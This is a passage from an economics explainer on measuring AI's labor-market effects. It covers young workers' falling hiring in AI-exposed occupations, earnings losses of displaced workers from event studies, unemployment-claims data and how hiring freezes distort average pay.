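This can reverse a comparison between occupations. Cashiers score low for AI exposure, so the missing programming jobs would raise unemployment in a low-exposure occupation, and a researcher might conclude that AI-exposed workers were doing relatively well. An experienced programmer who loses her job also drops out of the programmers' unemployment rate as soon as she starts work as a delivery driver.

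### Tracing young workers into and out of jobs

In January 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists Atkinson and Yamco avoided some of these problems in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They measured movements between employment, unemployment and being outside the labor force, instead of unemployment by occupation. The household survey makes this possible because it interviews the same people in consecutive months. If someone was outside the labor force in May and employed as a secretary in June, the survey records secretary as the occupation they entered.

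The analysis scores occupations from 0 to 1 for AI exposure, using a measure developed by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, and sorts them into three groups that each had about a third of total employment in 2024. The largest occupations are cashiers, cleaners and warehouse laborers in the least exposed group; drivers, retail salespeople and schoolteachers in the middle group; and retail supervisors, secretaries and customer service representatives in the most exposed group. Each occupation stays in the same group throughout, so a change in its score cannot be mistaken for a change in employment.

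Atkinson and Yamco then split workers into those aged 20 to 24 and those aged 25 to 55, which made six groups. The survey's panel has around 100,000 people, so some of these groups are small, and Atkinson and Yamco used 12-month averages to reduce the noise. This averaging means a sudden change would take months to show up fully.

Among young workers, the most exposed occupations' share of employment fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Employment in the other five groups held roughly steady or rose. The fall could have come from more layoffs, from unemployed people taking longer to find work, or from fewer people coming in from outside the labor force. Atkinson and Yamco checked each:

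| Movement | What happened to young workers in the most exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| From a job into unemployment | No increase, and no pattern by AI exposure at either age |
| From unemployment into a job | A decline, but in line with the other five groups |
| From outside the labor force straight into a job | A decline of more than 3 percentage points since November 2023 |

The last row shows how often people entering the labor force find work within the first month. Among young entrants, the rate held steady only for jobs with low AI exposure. Entrants who don't find work have no target occupation on record, so the rate is presumably a share of all young entrants. If so, for every 100 young people entering the labor force, at least three fewer now go straight into a highly exposed job. Atkinson and Yamco compared this drop with earlier business cycles and found that it was not typical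 of a downturn.

The result matches the "low hire, low fire" description, but only for one age group in one set of occupations. It also explains why layoff figures have shown so little. The study cannot show that AI was the cause, and Atkinson and Yamco say that something else correlated with exposure, such as education, could explain the pattern. Their method also misses people who never enter the labor force, including graduates who go straight to another degree.

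To see how much the decline could matter nationally, Atkinson and Yamco assumed that every missing young worker had become unemployed. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force, and 9 percent of the 0.9-point decline is 0.08 points. They round this to 0.1, the most the decline could have added to the national unemployment rate in almost three years. In today's labor force, 0.08 points would be about 140,000 people, a serious loss for an age group just starting work. Yet the national rate changed by more than 0.1 points in November 2026 alone, when none of the main household totals changed by a statistically significant amount.

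The estimate is an upper limit only for the period it covers, which ended in September 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since. It also limits only the effect on unemployment, so the amount of lost work could be larger. If the same 140,000 young people had stayed out of the labor force instead, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

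## Measuring what displaced workers lose

Displaced workers are people who lose an established job because their employer closes, cuts staff or abolishes the position. Matching one month's interviews with the next can show whether they have found work, but not what losing the old job cost them, because much of that cost comes after they have found another job and left the unemployment figures. To measure it, economists use payroll or tax records that cover the same people for a decade or more, and compare displaced workers with similar workers who kept their jobs.

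### Earnings before and after a layoff

Suppose five workers who each earn $50,000 a year lose their jobs when a factory closes. Three years later, four of them earn $52,000, $48,000, $45,000 and $35,000, and the fifth earns nothing. Similar workers elsewhere also started on $50,000 and now earn an average of $54,000.

| | Mean before | Mean three years later | Change | Loss compared with similar workers |
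|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five displaced workers | $50,000 | $36,000 | −$14,000 | $18,000 (36%) |
| The four who have earnings | $50,000 | $45,000 | −$5,000 | $9,000 (18%) |
| Similar workers | $50,000 | $54,000 | +$4,000 | |

The other workers' $4,000 raise counts towards the loss because the five displaced workers would probably have received it too had they kept their jobs. Leaving out the person who earns nothing cuts the measured loss in half. Researchers can drop such people unintentionally, because they often analyze the logarithm of earnings, and zero has no logarithm.

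An event study makes the same comparison for every year before and after the job loss. In simplified notation, researchers estimate:

earningsᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + b × ageᵢₜ + Σ δₖ × Dₖᵢₜ + errorᵢₜ

Here aᵢ is worker i's usual earnings, and gₜ is the change in year t that is common to all workers' earnings. Dₖᵢₜ is 1 if year t comes k years after worker i lost a job, and 0 otherwise. It is always 0 for workers in the comparison group. k is negative for years before the job loss, and the earliest years are the baseline. The result of interest is δₖ, the average gap between what displaced workers earned k years after losing their jobs and what they would have earned if their pay had followed the comparison group's path. In the example, δ₃ is −$18,000.

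If the two groups' earnings moved together until shortly before the layoff, the comparison group is probably a fair guide to what the displaced workers would have earned without it. Researchers concentrate on mass layoffs because a firm that dismisses one person may be choosing its weakest performer, whose pay might have lagged anyway. That is less likely when a firm closes or lays off a third of its staff.

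### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) set the pattern for this research. Their 1992 working paper describes a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's employees, with quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. Each worker studied had been with their firm since at least 1974. Those who left between 1980 and 1986 counted as part of a mass layoff if their firm's employment in the year after they left was more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak.

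These workers' earnings began to fall behind about three years before they left. Six years after leaving, they earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25 percent, with little sign of recovery after the third year. Because the decline started early, using only the last year in the old job as the baseline would have made the estimated loss nearly 50 percent smaller.

Former manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost 18 to 20 percent of their earnings, whether or not they stayed in the same narrow industry. Those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. The layoffs also seem to have hurt people who kept their jobs. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with coworkers who stayed at the same firms, the estimated loss five years after the layoff shrank from $1,500 a quarter to $1,200, because the stayers' pay had fallen behind too.

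The study's main weakness is its treatment of people with no recorded earnings. About 20 percent of the long-serving workers who left their firms never again had earnings in Pennsylvania's records. Some were unemployed, but others had retired, moved to another state or started working for themselves. Counting all of them as earning nothing would overstate the loss, so the study included only people with some earnings in every calendar year. That rule excludes anyone who was out of work for a whole calendar year, so the study probably understates the loss.

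### The national cost, with zeros included

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, largely avoided this problem by using Social Security earnings records for 1974 to 2008, which follow people across state lines. They kept years with zero earnings. (People who became self-employed may still appear to earn nothing, because the records used cover only wages and salaries.)

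Their main results are for men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They defined a mass layoff as one in which the firm's workforce shrank by at least 30 percent over two years and did not recover. They compared the displaced men with similar men who stayed with their employer in the year of the layoff and the next two years.

| Loss as a share of earnings before the layoff | Displaced in an expansion | Displaced in a recession |
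|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15–20% |

To express 20 years of losses as one figure, Davis and von Wachter discounted later losses by 5 percent a year, so $10,000 lost in the eleventh year counts as about $6,100. The total came to 1.4 years of previous earnings for men displaced when the national unemployment rate was below 6 percent and 2.8 years for those displaced when it was above 8 percent.

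An unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, as in November 2026, therefore does not mean that displaced workers lose little. The national rate may also poorly reflect conditions in one line of work. In Pennsylvania, losses were larger in depressed areas, and Jacobson and colleagues estimated that they would have been about 30 percent smaller if the whole state's job market had been as strong as Philadelphia's. If AI reduced demand for the same skills at many firms at once, workers with those skills could face recession-like conditions while national unemployment stayed low.

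### Fewer hours, lower pay or a worse employer

Earnings can fall because people work less or because they are paid less per hour. Most earnings records do not include hours, but employers in Washington State must report them. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) uses Washington's records to separate the two causes.

The study compared 2,690 workers who lost jobs around mass layoffs in 2008–2010 with 13,290 who stayed with their employers through 2014. Workers in both groups had at least six years with the same employer. The table gives the losses in log points, which can be added together and are close to percentages when changes are small. A fall of 16.4 log points is about 15 percent, and a fall of 55.2 is about 42 percent.

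| | Quarter after the job loss | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | −55.2 | −16.4 |
| Hours worked | −42.3 | −4.7 |
| Hourly pay | −13.4 | −11.5 |

At first, about three-quarters of the earnings loss came from working fewer hours. Five years later, hours had nearly recovered, and lower hourly pay accounted for 70 percent of the loss. By then the share of displaced workers who had a job was only about 2.5 percentage points lower than it would have been without the layoffs, so an employment rate would have shown almost none of the loss.

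Lachowska and colleagues then asked how much of the fall in hourly pay came from losing a better-paying employer. Some firms pay all their workers more than other firms would pay the same people. Researchers can estimate this premium from job changes. If people's pay typically rises 10 percent when they join a firm and falls 10 percent when they leave, the firm's premium is about 10 percent.

Losing an employer's pay premium explained only 17 percent of the fall in displaced workers' hourly pay after five years. Seventy percent of displaced workers had moved to employers in the same fifth of the premium range or a higher one, but most of them were still paid less than before. Another 57 percent of the fall came from losing a good match, meaning a job that paid more than would be expected from what the worker usually earns and the employer usually pays. The remaining 26 percent includes the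 effects of lost seniority and any stigma from being laid off.

German researchers have found that lost employer premiums explain almost all of the fall in displaced workers' pay in Germany. Lachowska and colleagues applied the same methods to their own data and still found that these premiums explained only a small part of the loss. They speculate that Germany's formal occupational training makes skills easier to carry from one employer to another.

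The form of the loss also depended on how long people had been in the job. Workers with three or four years at their employer lost about as much in earnings five years after losing their jobs (15.3 log points), but nearly all of it came from shorter hours. Their hourly pay was only 1.3 log points lower, so a measure of hourly pay would miss most of their loss.

### How much the sample matters

Lachowska and colleagues' main results, like those for Pennsylvania, leave out displaced workers who went a whole calendar year without recorded earnings. An appendix to the working paper adds back 1,509 of these workers, which enlarges the displaced group by more than half. After five years, this larger group earned 22 percent (24.8 log points) less than expected in quarters when they had earnings. They were also 18 percent less likely to have any earnings in a given quarter.

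If every quarter without recorded earnings was a quarter without pay, average earnings were roughly 64 percent of their expected level (0.78 × 0.82). That is a loss of about 36 percent, compared with 15 percent in the main sample. Some of the people added back had left the state or become self-employed, so the true loss is probably between those two figures.

Estimates of earnings losses also depend on the comparison group. Workers who stay with one employer for seven years after the start of a severe recession have been fortunate. When Lachowska and colleagues added people who later changed employers to the comparison group, the estimated five-year earnings loss fell from 16.4 to 8.0 log points. The larger estimate compares losing a job with keeping it for years, while the smaller one compares losing a job with facing the normal risks of working life. Both are legitimate, but readers need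 to know which one a study reports.

### The Displaced Workers Supplement

Results from earnings records usually take years to appear. A quicker source is the Displaced Workers Supplement, a set of extra questions added to the household survey every second January since 1984. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years. That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of the 3.3 million had found work, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were outside the labor force.

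Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the previous survey. This figure has the same flaw as median pay, because it covers only people who have found full-time work and reported their old pay. Of these roughly 1.34 million people, 656,000 earned at least as much as before, or only about 20 percent of all 3.3 million displaced workers, although some of the others had lost part-time jobs or did not report their old pay.

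The three-year rule excludes most young displaced workers. Only 54,000 of the 3.3 million workers counted under it were aged 20 to 24. The Bureau also reports a total of 7.4 million without the rule, including 593,000 people of that age. But the more detailed tables, including the comparison of old and new pay, cover only the long-serving group.

People also have to remember their old pay and why they left a job up to three years earlier, and they may misreport either. The re-employment rate counts everyone equally, whether they lost a job in January 2023 and have had three years to find another or lost one in December 2025 and have had a month. The supplement also has no comparison group to show what displaced workers would have earned by now had they kept their jobs. Davis and von Wachter give the missing comparison group as one reason the supplement tends to show smaller losses than earnings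 records do.

The survey is also slow for tracking AI. Someone who loses a job in 2026 cannot report it until January 2028. The survey asks whether the employer closed, lacked work or abolished the position, but none of the listed reasons mentions technology. In the latest tables, 29.5 percent of people displaced from office and administrative support jobs were unemployed, compared with an average of 18.3 percent. That gap is worth watching, but it could easily be due to chance, because the group numbers 316,000, which in a survey of this size means roughly a hundred respondents.

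### When technology changes the work

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, linked the supplement to the skills that employers asked for in online job advertisements. They used growing demand for computer and software skills as a sign that technology was changing an occupation. By their estimate, technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. New openings in a displaced worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to a lower-paying occupation where the old skills are still useful.

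This suggests that AI could make layoffs more costly even when it does not cause them. A bookkeeper who loses her job when her employer goes bankrupt may find that other firms now want bookkeepers who can supervise AI systems. AI would then increase her loss, but a count of AI layoffs would not include her.

In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) used Dutch data on firms' automation spending from 2000 to 2016 to identify years when a firm's spending jumped. They compared workers at these firms with workers at firms that made a similar jump several years later. Automation made existing workers more likely to leave their employer. Over five years, these workers lost a total of about 9 percent of one year's earnings, mainly because they spent fewer days in work. Losses were larger for older workers.

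That loss is far smaller than the 1.4 years of earnings in Davis and von Wachter's study, but the two figures are averages over different people. The Dutch average covers everyone who was at the firm when it automated, including those who kept their jobs. If one worker in 11 lost a full year's pay and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would also be about 9 percent of a year's pay. Automation can therefore cause a small average loss across a firm's workforce even when a few workers lose a great deal.

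The effects can also differ between people already in an occupation and those who would have entered it later. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied such a case in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the US network. Different cities got it at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities before and after the change.

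Most telephone operators' jobs disappeared, but later cohorts of young women were just as likely to have work, because secretarial and service jobs grew. Feigenbaum and Gross linked individuals across censuses and found that women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later. Employment figures for young women in the affected cities would not have shown these losses.

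AI may not follow the same pattern. The evidence on young workers so far points to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which would put more of the burden on newcomers. The operators' history is also limited reassurance about newcomers, because their outcomes depended on growth in other office and service work, and AI could affect many of those jobs too.

### Places that recovered without their workers

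Employment totals also hid individual losses in a more recent case, import competition from China. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used linked records of workers and employers to follow US local labor markets from 2000 to 2019. In the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, manufacturing employment fell and kept falling, but total employment more than recovered after 2010.

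The recovery came mostly from young adults who had been below working age when the imports surged and from immigrants taking their first US jobs. They filled new positions in health care, education, shops and restaurants. Few former manufacturing workers moved into those industries. Most of the original workers did not leave the area or stop working altogether, but they did not fully regain their lost earnings.

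Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs and loses 100 in its factories. Ten years later, 110 young people and newcomers have found work in its hospital and shops, so the town has 1,010 jobs. That total would be the same whether all 100 factory workers stayed unemployed or took lower-paid jobs in place of other workers. The employment-to-population ratio is a better guide than the job count, and it stayed low in the exposed areas. But it cannot show whether the people working now are the ones who lost their jobs.

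The same could happen in an occupation or industry that adopts AI. If employment fell and then returned to its old level, the people hired would benefit, but the rebound would not show that those who lost their jobs had recovered.

### Unemployment claims in California

In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted new benefit claims by the AI exposure of the job each person had lost. Through May 2026, they found no statewide surge in claims from the high-exposure group, which includes software developers and customer service representatives. The group made up 30.3 percent of all claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–2019.

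Claims did rise among college graduates. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees who had worked in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations rose less. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area, by over 50 percent, and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

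The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the first part of this rise. Claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT's release, while technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants had also begun to rise before the release. Hyman and colleagues think pandemic-era causes explain less convincingly why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026, but they call the pattern an early signal, not proof that AI caused it.

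The researchers also tested whether unemployment claims would pick up AI layoffs, using six large employers that had announced layoffs and linked them to AI. Claims from these firms' workers jumped in the week of the layoffs, and most came from people in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 58 percent of the affected workers filed a claim within ten weeks. Claims data can therefore detect a large layoff, but they miss many of the people in it, including those who quickly find other work.

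Data on benefit claims are available much sooner than an event study of earnings, but they show only that someone lost a job, not how much the person's earnings fell afterward. Young workers often do not qualify for benefits, so the lack of an unusual rise in their claims is weak evidence that AI has not displaced them.

### People outside the comparison

Studies of mass layoffs cover only part of the workforce. In the industries Davis and von Wachter covered, 31 to 36 percent of male workers aged 50 or younger met their conditions on length of service and firm size. The average losses they found may not apply to people in small firms or short-lived jobs. Layoff studies also leave out freelancers, who have no employer to lay them off.

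The method also misses gradual cuts. If a firm with 1,000 employees shrinks by 5 percent a year, it loses just under 10 percent of its staff in two years, far below the 30 percent that counts as a mass layoff. After seven years it has lost about 300 people, but Davis and von Wachter would have classed none of them as displaced. Their method would also have excluded these workers from the comparison group in the years around their departure, so their losses would not have appeared in the results.

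Like the Atlanta Fed's tracker, an event study misses people who have never been hired, because they have no earlier pay to compare.

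## Pay and hiring in occupations exposed to AI

People whom employers never hire have no earnings to track, but their absence shows up in headcounts. If a bank stops recruiting graduates, it will soon have fewer staff aged 22 to 25, because nobody replaces the ones who turn 26. With payroll records that include each worker's age and occupation, researchers can compare the number of young people in occupations where AI could do much of the work with the number in occupations where it could do little.

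### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, make this comparison with records from the payroll company ADP. They track 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Keeping the same firms throughout prevents changes in ADP's customers from being mistaken for changes in hiring. But it leaves out new firms and firms that closed, which may be why employment in the sample grew 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while national payrolls grew 3.1 percent. The sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in AI-exposed occupations.

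Their main measure of AI exposure, which Atkinson and Yamco also used, is based on GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take on each task in O*NET, a database of what American occupations involve. The second measure comes from the AI company Anthropic and shows how often people actually use its Claude model for an occupation's tasks. It also separates uses in which Claude does the task with little human involvement, such as formatting a document, from uses in which it helps a person do the task, such as checking their reasoning.

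The researchers rank occupations by exposure and divide them into fifths. The fifths have about the same number of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In a similar ADP sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks on a public dashboard, the most exposed fifth had 38.3 percent of jobs in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4 percent.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
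|---|---|
| All workers | About +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Ages 22–25, other three fifths | About +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | About −2% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |

Employment of young people in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. Had it grown as it did in the other occupations, it would have risen 10 percent. It was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

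The 19 percent shortfall compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, but it is easy to misread as the share of their jobs that have disappeared. Suppose there are 100 young people in each group, and ten who would have become bank tellers become warehouse workers instead. The groups change to 90 and 110, and the same calculation gives an 18 percent shortfall, although all 200 still have jobs.

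Something like this may explain much of the gap. In November 2022, about 57 percent of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in those occupations fell 11 percent, which reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points. The remaining 2 percent loss is still poor, because employment grew in every older age group.

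The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how employment growth varied with each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where use of AI to automate tasks was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. The gap was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Use of AI to help with tasks had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

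Between 2022 and 2024, employment at ages 22 to 25 in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was only 2.2 points in national data from the American Community Survey, and the margin of error includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than the others. A change in the survey's population estimates may explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that there are legitimate questions about how well the ADP figures represent the wider economy. The evidence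 of a large gap is therefore good for white-collar industries but doubtful for the workforce as a whole.

These comparisons don't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some divergence began before ChatGPT.

### Fewer hires

Brynjolfsson and colleagues check whether the fall came from less hiring or more departures. They count a hire when a firm's payroll includes someone who was not on it the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They divide each 12-month total by the group's headcount a year earlier.

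Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages, in occupations with high and low exposure. Young workers' separation rate dropped no less in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. But hiring fell more in the exposed occupations. The researchers also checked whether more young workers were turning 26 or switching to less exposed occupations, and found little change in either. That check covers only people who already had jobs in the sample, so it would miss graduates who chose a different kind of first job.

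A modest cut in hiring can produce a fall of this size. In a hypothetical occupation with 25 workers at each age from 22 to 25, where everyone joins at 22 and nobody quits, 25 people turn 26 each year and 25 new hires replace them. If employers start hiring 22 people a year, this group of 100 shrinks by three a year. After three years and seven months, the time from November 2022 to June 2026, it has about 89 members, even though nobody has lost a job. Because the group relies on new hires to replace people who turn 26, a slowdown in hiring affects it first, whatever the cause.

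Two other sources also point to hiring. Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed found fewer young people moving straight into exposed jobs from outside the labor force. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, their colleagues Dodini and Smith studied job advertisements in Texas. They measured exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that people already use Claude to automate, and compared occupations within the same industry. For each additional 10 percentage points of exposure, advertisements had fallen by an extra 5 percent by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent by early 2025. The national pattern was similar.

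Dodini and Smith estimate that exposure to AI automation reduced the total number of online job advertisements in Texas by 2.6 percent in 2025. Firms that had existed throughout the period cut their advertisements about as much as the market as a whole, so the decline did not come mainly from new companies that need fewer staff. Fewer than half of the advertisements firms typically post ask for more than two years' experience, so the cuts probably fall heavily on beginners. However, advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to post more openings they don't seriously intend to fill.

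### How a hiring freeze raises average pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign that young workers' pay fell along with their employment, as it might have if AI had reduced demand for them. Average base pay, adjusted for inflation, followed much the same path in occupations with high and low exposure to AI at every age.

However, a drop in the hiring of beginners could hide a fall in pay. At a firm with 100 employees, for example, 95 stay over a year and their weekly pay rises 3 percent, from $1,000 to $1,030. The other five, who earned $1,200 a week, retire. The firm would normally replace them with five beginners on $600 a week.

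| | Average pay before | Average pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five beginners join | $1,010 | $1,008.50 | −0.15% |
| Nobody joins | $1,010 | $1,030 | +2.0% |

Everyone who stays gets the same raise in both rows. The hiring freeze adds just over 2 percentage points to growth in average pay because there are no low-paid new hires, who usually pull the average down. An outsider comparing two such firms might conclude that the one that had stopped hiring treated its staff better.

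The distortion is probably smaller in the ADP data. According to the dashboard, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of all jobs in November 2022, and 66 percent of all jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If 57 percent of the young workers were in those occupations, they made up only about 6.4 percent of the workers there. Had their number grown by 10 percent instead of falling by 11 percent, those occupations would now have about 1.3 percent more workers. If the missing workers would have earned 60 percent of the average, their absence has raised average pay there by about 0.5 percent over more than three and a half years.

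The distortion could be larger within the youngest group. If firms have hired few 22-year-olds, the remaining workers under 26 are older and have been in their jobs longer, so they earn more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked two narrower groups.

Among job-stayers, whose average pay does not rise just because fewer beginners are hired, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. The slowdown was not limited to young workers, and it was small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older new hires rose modestly faster in exposed occupations.

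These checks make a large hidden fall in base pay unlikely, but average starting pay can also mislead because it counts only the people hired. Suppose a firm used to hire ten graduates a year, paying the five strongest $1,200 a week and the others $1,000. If it now hires only the five strongest and pays them $1,100, average starting pay is still $1,100, even though pay for the strongest graduates has fallen 8 percent and the other five have no job there.

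Base pay also excludes bonuses, commissions, overtime and company shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that these extras are largest in the high-income occupations most exposed to AI, so total pay could have risen or fallen there without affecting their results. They also suggest two reasons why base pay has changed so little. AI may raise the value of some work and lower the value of other work, with the effects roughly canceling out, or pay may be slow to adjust. Employers rarely cut the pay of current employees, so weaker demand could reduce hiring for some time before it reduces pay.

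### Fewer jobs and higher pay in computer services

Other economists see steady or rising pay as evidence that AI is doing more than replacing workers. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed argued in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026) that if AI were simply automating jobs, both employment and pay should fall. In computer systems design, an industry that includes many software firms, employment had fallen 5 percent since the autumn of 2022, but average weekly pay had risen 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally.

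The fall in employment is well documented and has continued. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026) shows that the industry had 2.366 million jobs in July 2026, 1.2 percent fewer than in July 2025. Almost all of that loss came before March, and the number has hardly changed since.

The pay figures are harder to interpret. Average hourly earnings grew by about 4.3 percent a year between April 2021 and October 2026, and at that pace a 7.5 percent rise takes less than two years. Davis was writing more than three years after his starting point, so his pay figures probably end well before his article appeared or come from a series that grew more slowly.

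Measured pay growth also depends on the starting year. Pay per full-time-equivalent employee in the industry rose 13.8 percent in two years, from $149,118 in 2022 to $169,664 in 2024, according to *Wage and salary accruals per full-time equivalent employee* (2025), a data series from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. This supports Davis's finding of rapid growth. But pay had dipped in 2022, so part of the rise since then looks like a recovery. Measured from 2021, pay rose 11.8 percent over three years, no faster than average hourly earnings.

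By Davis's figures, pay in the industry rose about 8.6 percent relative to the national average (1.167 ÷ 1.075), and a net loss of 5 percent of staff can explain only part of that rise. If 5 of every 100 workers left without being replaced and nobody else's pay changed, average pay would rise by at most 5.3 percent (100 ÷ 95), and that assumes the five had earned nothing. If they had earned half the average, it would rise by 2.6 percent (97.5 ÷ 95).

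Replacing junior staff with senior staff could raise average pay further. If a firm replaces a worker earning half the average salary with one earning one and a half times the average, total pay rises by one average salary and headcount stays the same, so replacing 1 percent of staff this way raises average pay by about 1 percent. Firms would have had to replace about 6 percent of their staff this way to explain the rest of the gap. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of all workers in the dashboard's sample, so unless the industry employs a far larger share of them, firms would have had to replace nearly all their workers in that age group. Losses among low-paid staff of other ages could have contributed, but higher pay for the people who remained probably accounts for some of the increase.

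Computer systems design is also unusual among industries exposed to AI. Davis found that in the most exposed tenth of industries, employment had fallen 1 percent and pay had risen 8.5 percent, only one point more than nationally. A small change in who works in those industries could account for the one-point difference. Across 205 occupations, he found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth.

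### When experience becomes more valuable

Davis explains these results by distinguishing between book knowledge and knowledge gained through experience. If AI can supply only book knowledge, it can replace a new graduate while making an experienced colleague more productive. To test this, he calculated each occupation's experience premium, which is the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The premium is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts, with a median of 40 percent across occupations.

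| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in wage growth for each standard deviation of AI exposure |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| High (90th percentile) | +0.2 points |

Davis finds that pay grew fastest in occupations with the largest premiums for experience, and concludes that AI complements experienced workers where experience matters most. But a hiring freeze could produce the same pattern without giving anyone a bigger raise. Take an occupation in which 10 of every 100 workers are beginners, and suppose that five of the beginners leave and nobody replaces them. If experienced workers earn 10 percent more than beginners, average pay rises by 0.4 percent. With a 40 percent premium it rises by 1.4 percent, and with a 100 percent premium by 2.5 percent.

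However, a composition effect cannot explain the negative figure at the bottom of the range. If beginners and experienced workers earn the same, losing beginners doesn't change average pay. Slower wage growth in exposed occupations that pay little extra for experience is therefore better evidence of an actual effect on pay, although hardly any occupation has an experience premium of zero.

Davis draws on a theory that Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, set out in full. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some needing more expertise than others, and assume that each worker has to be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. The effect of automation then depends on which tasks it removes:

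- If machines take over the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise on average. Fewer people can do it well enough, so pay rises and employment falls.
- If machines take over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for what is left. Employment rises and pay falls.

Their main example is a pair of clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that needed judgment. In inventory work, computers took over the more skilled tasks, such as checking stock against specifications, and left clerks with counting and shelving.

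| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks each occupation had gained or lost, and estimated each task's expertise from how rare and specialized the words describing it were. Occupations that lost their less expert tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling pay and rising employment. Occupations whose number of tasks grew tended to grow in both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting clerks' jobs,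 that each clerk could do more work and employers needed only so much of it.

Davis's starting assumption is too simple. The theory shows that automation can raise pay while reducing employment, so higher pay does not prove that workers as a group have benefited. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson 2026) says that this kind of automation "winnows out less expert workers" while making the remaining expertise more valuable. Average pay in the occupation then rises both because the remaining workers get raises and because lower-paid workers have left, which is a composition effect.

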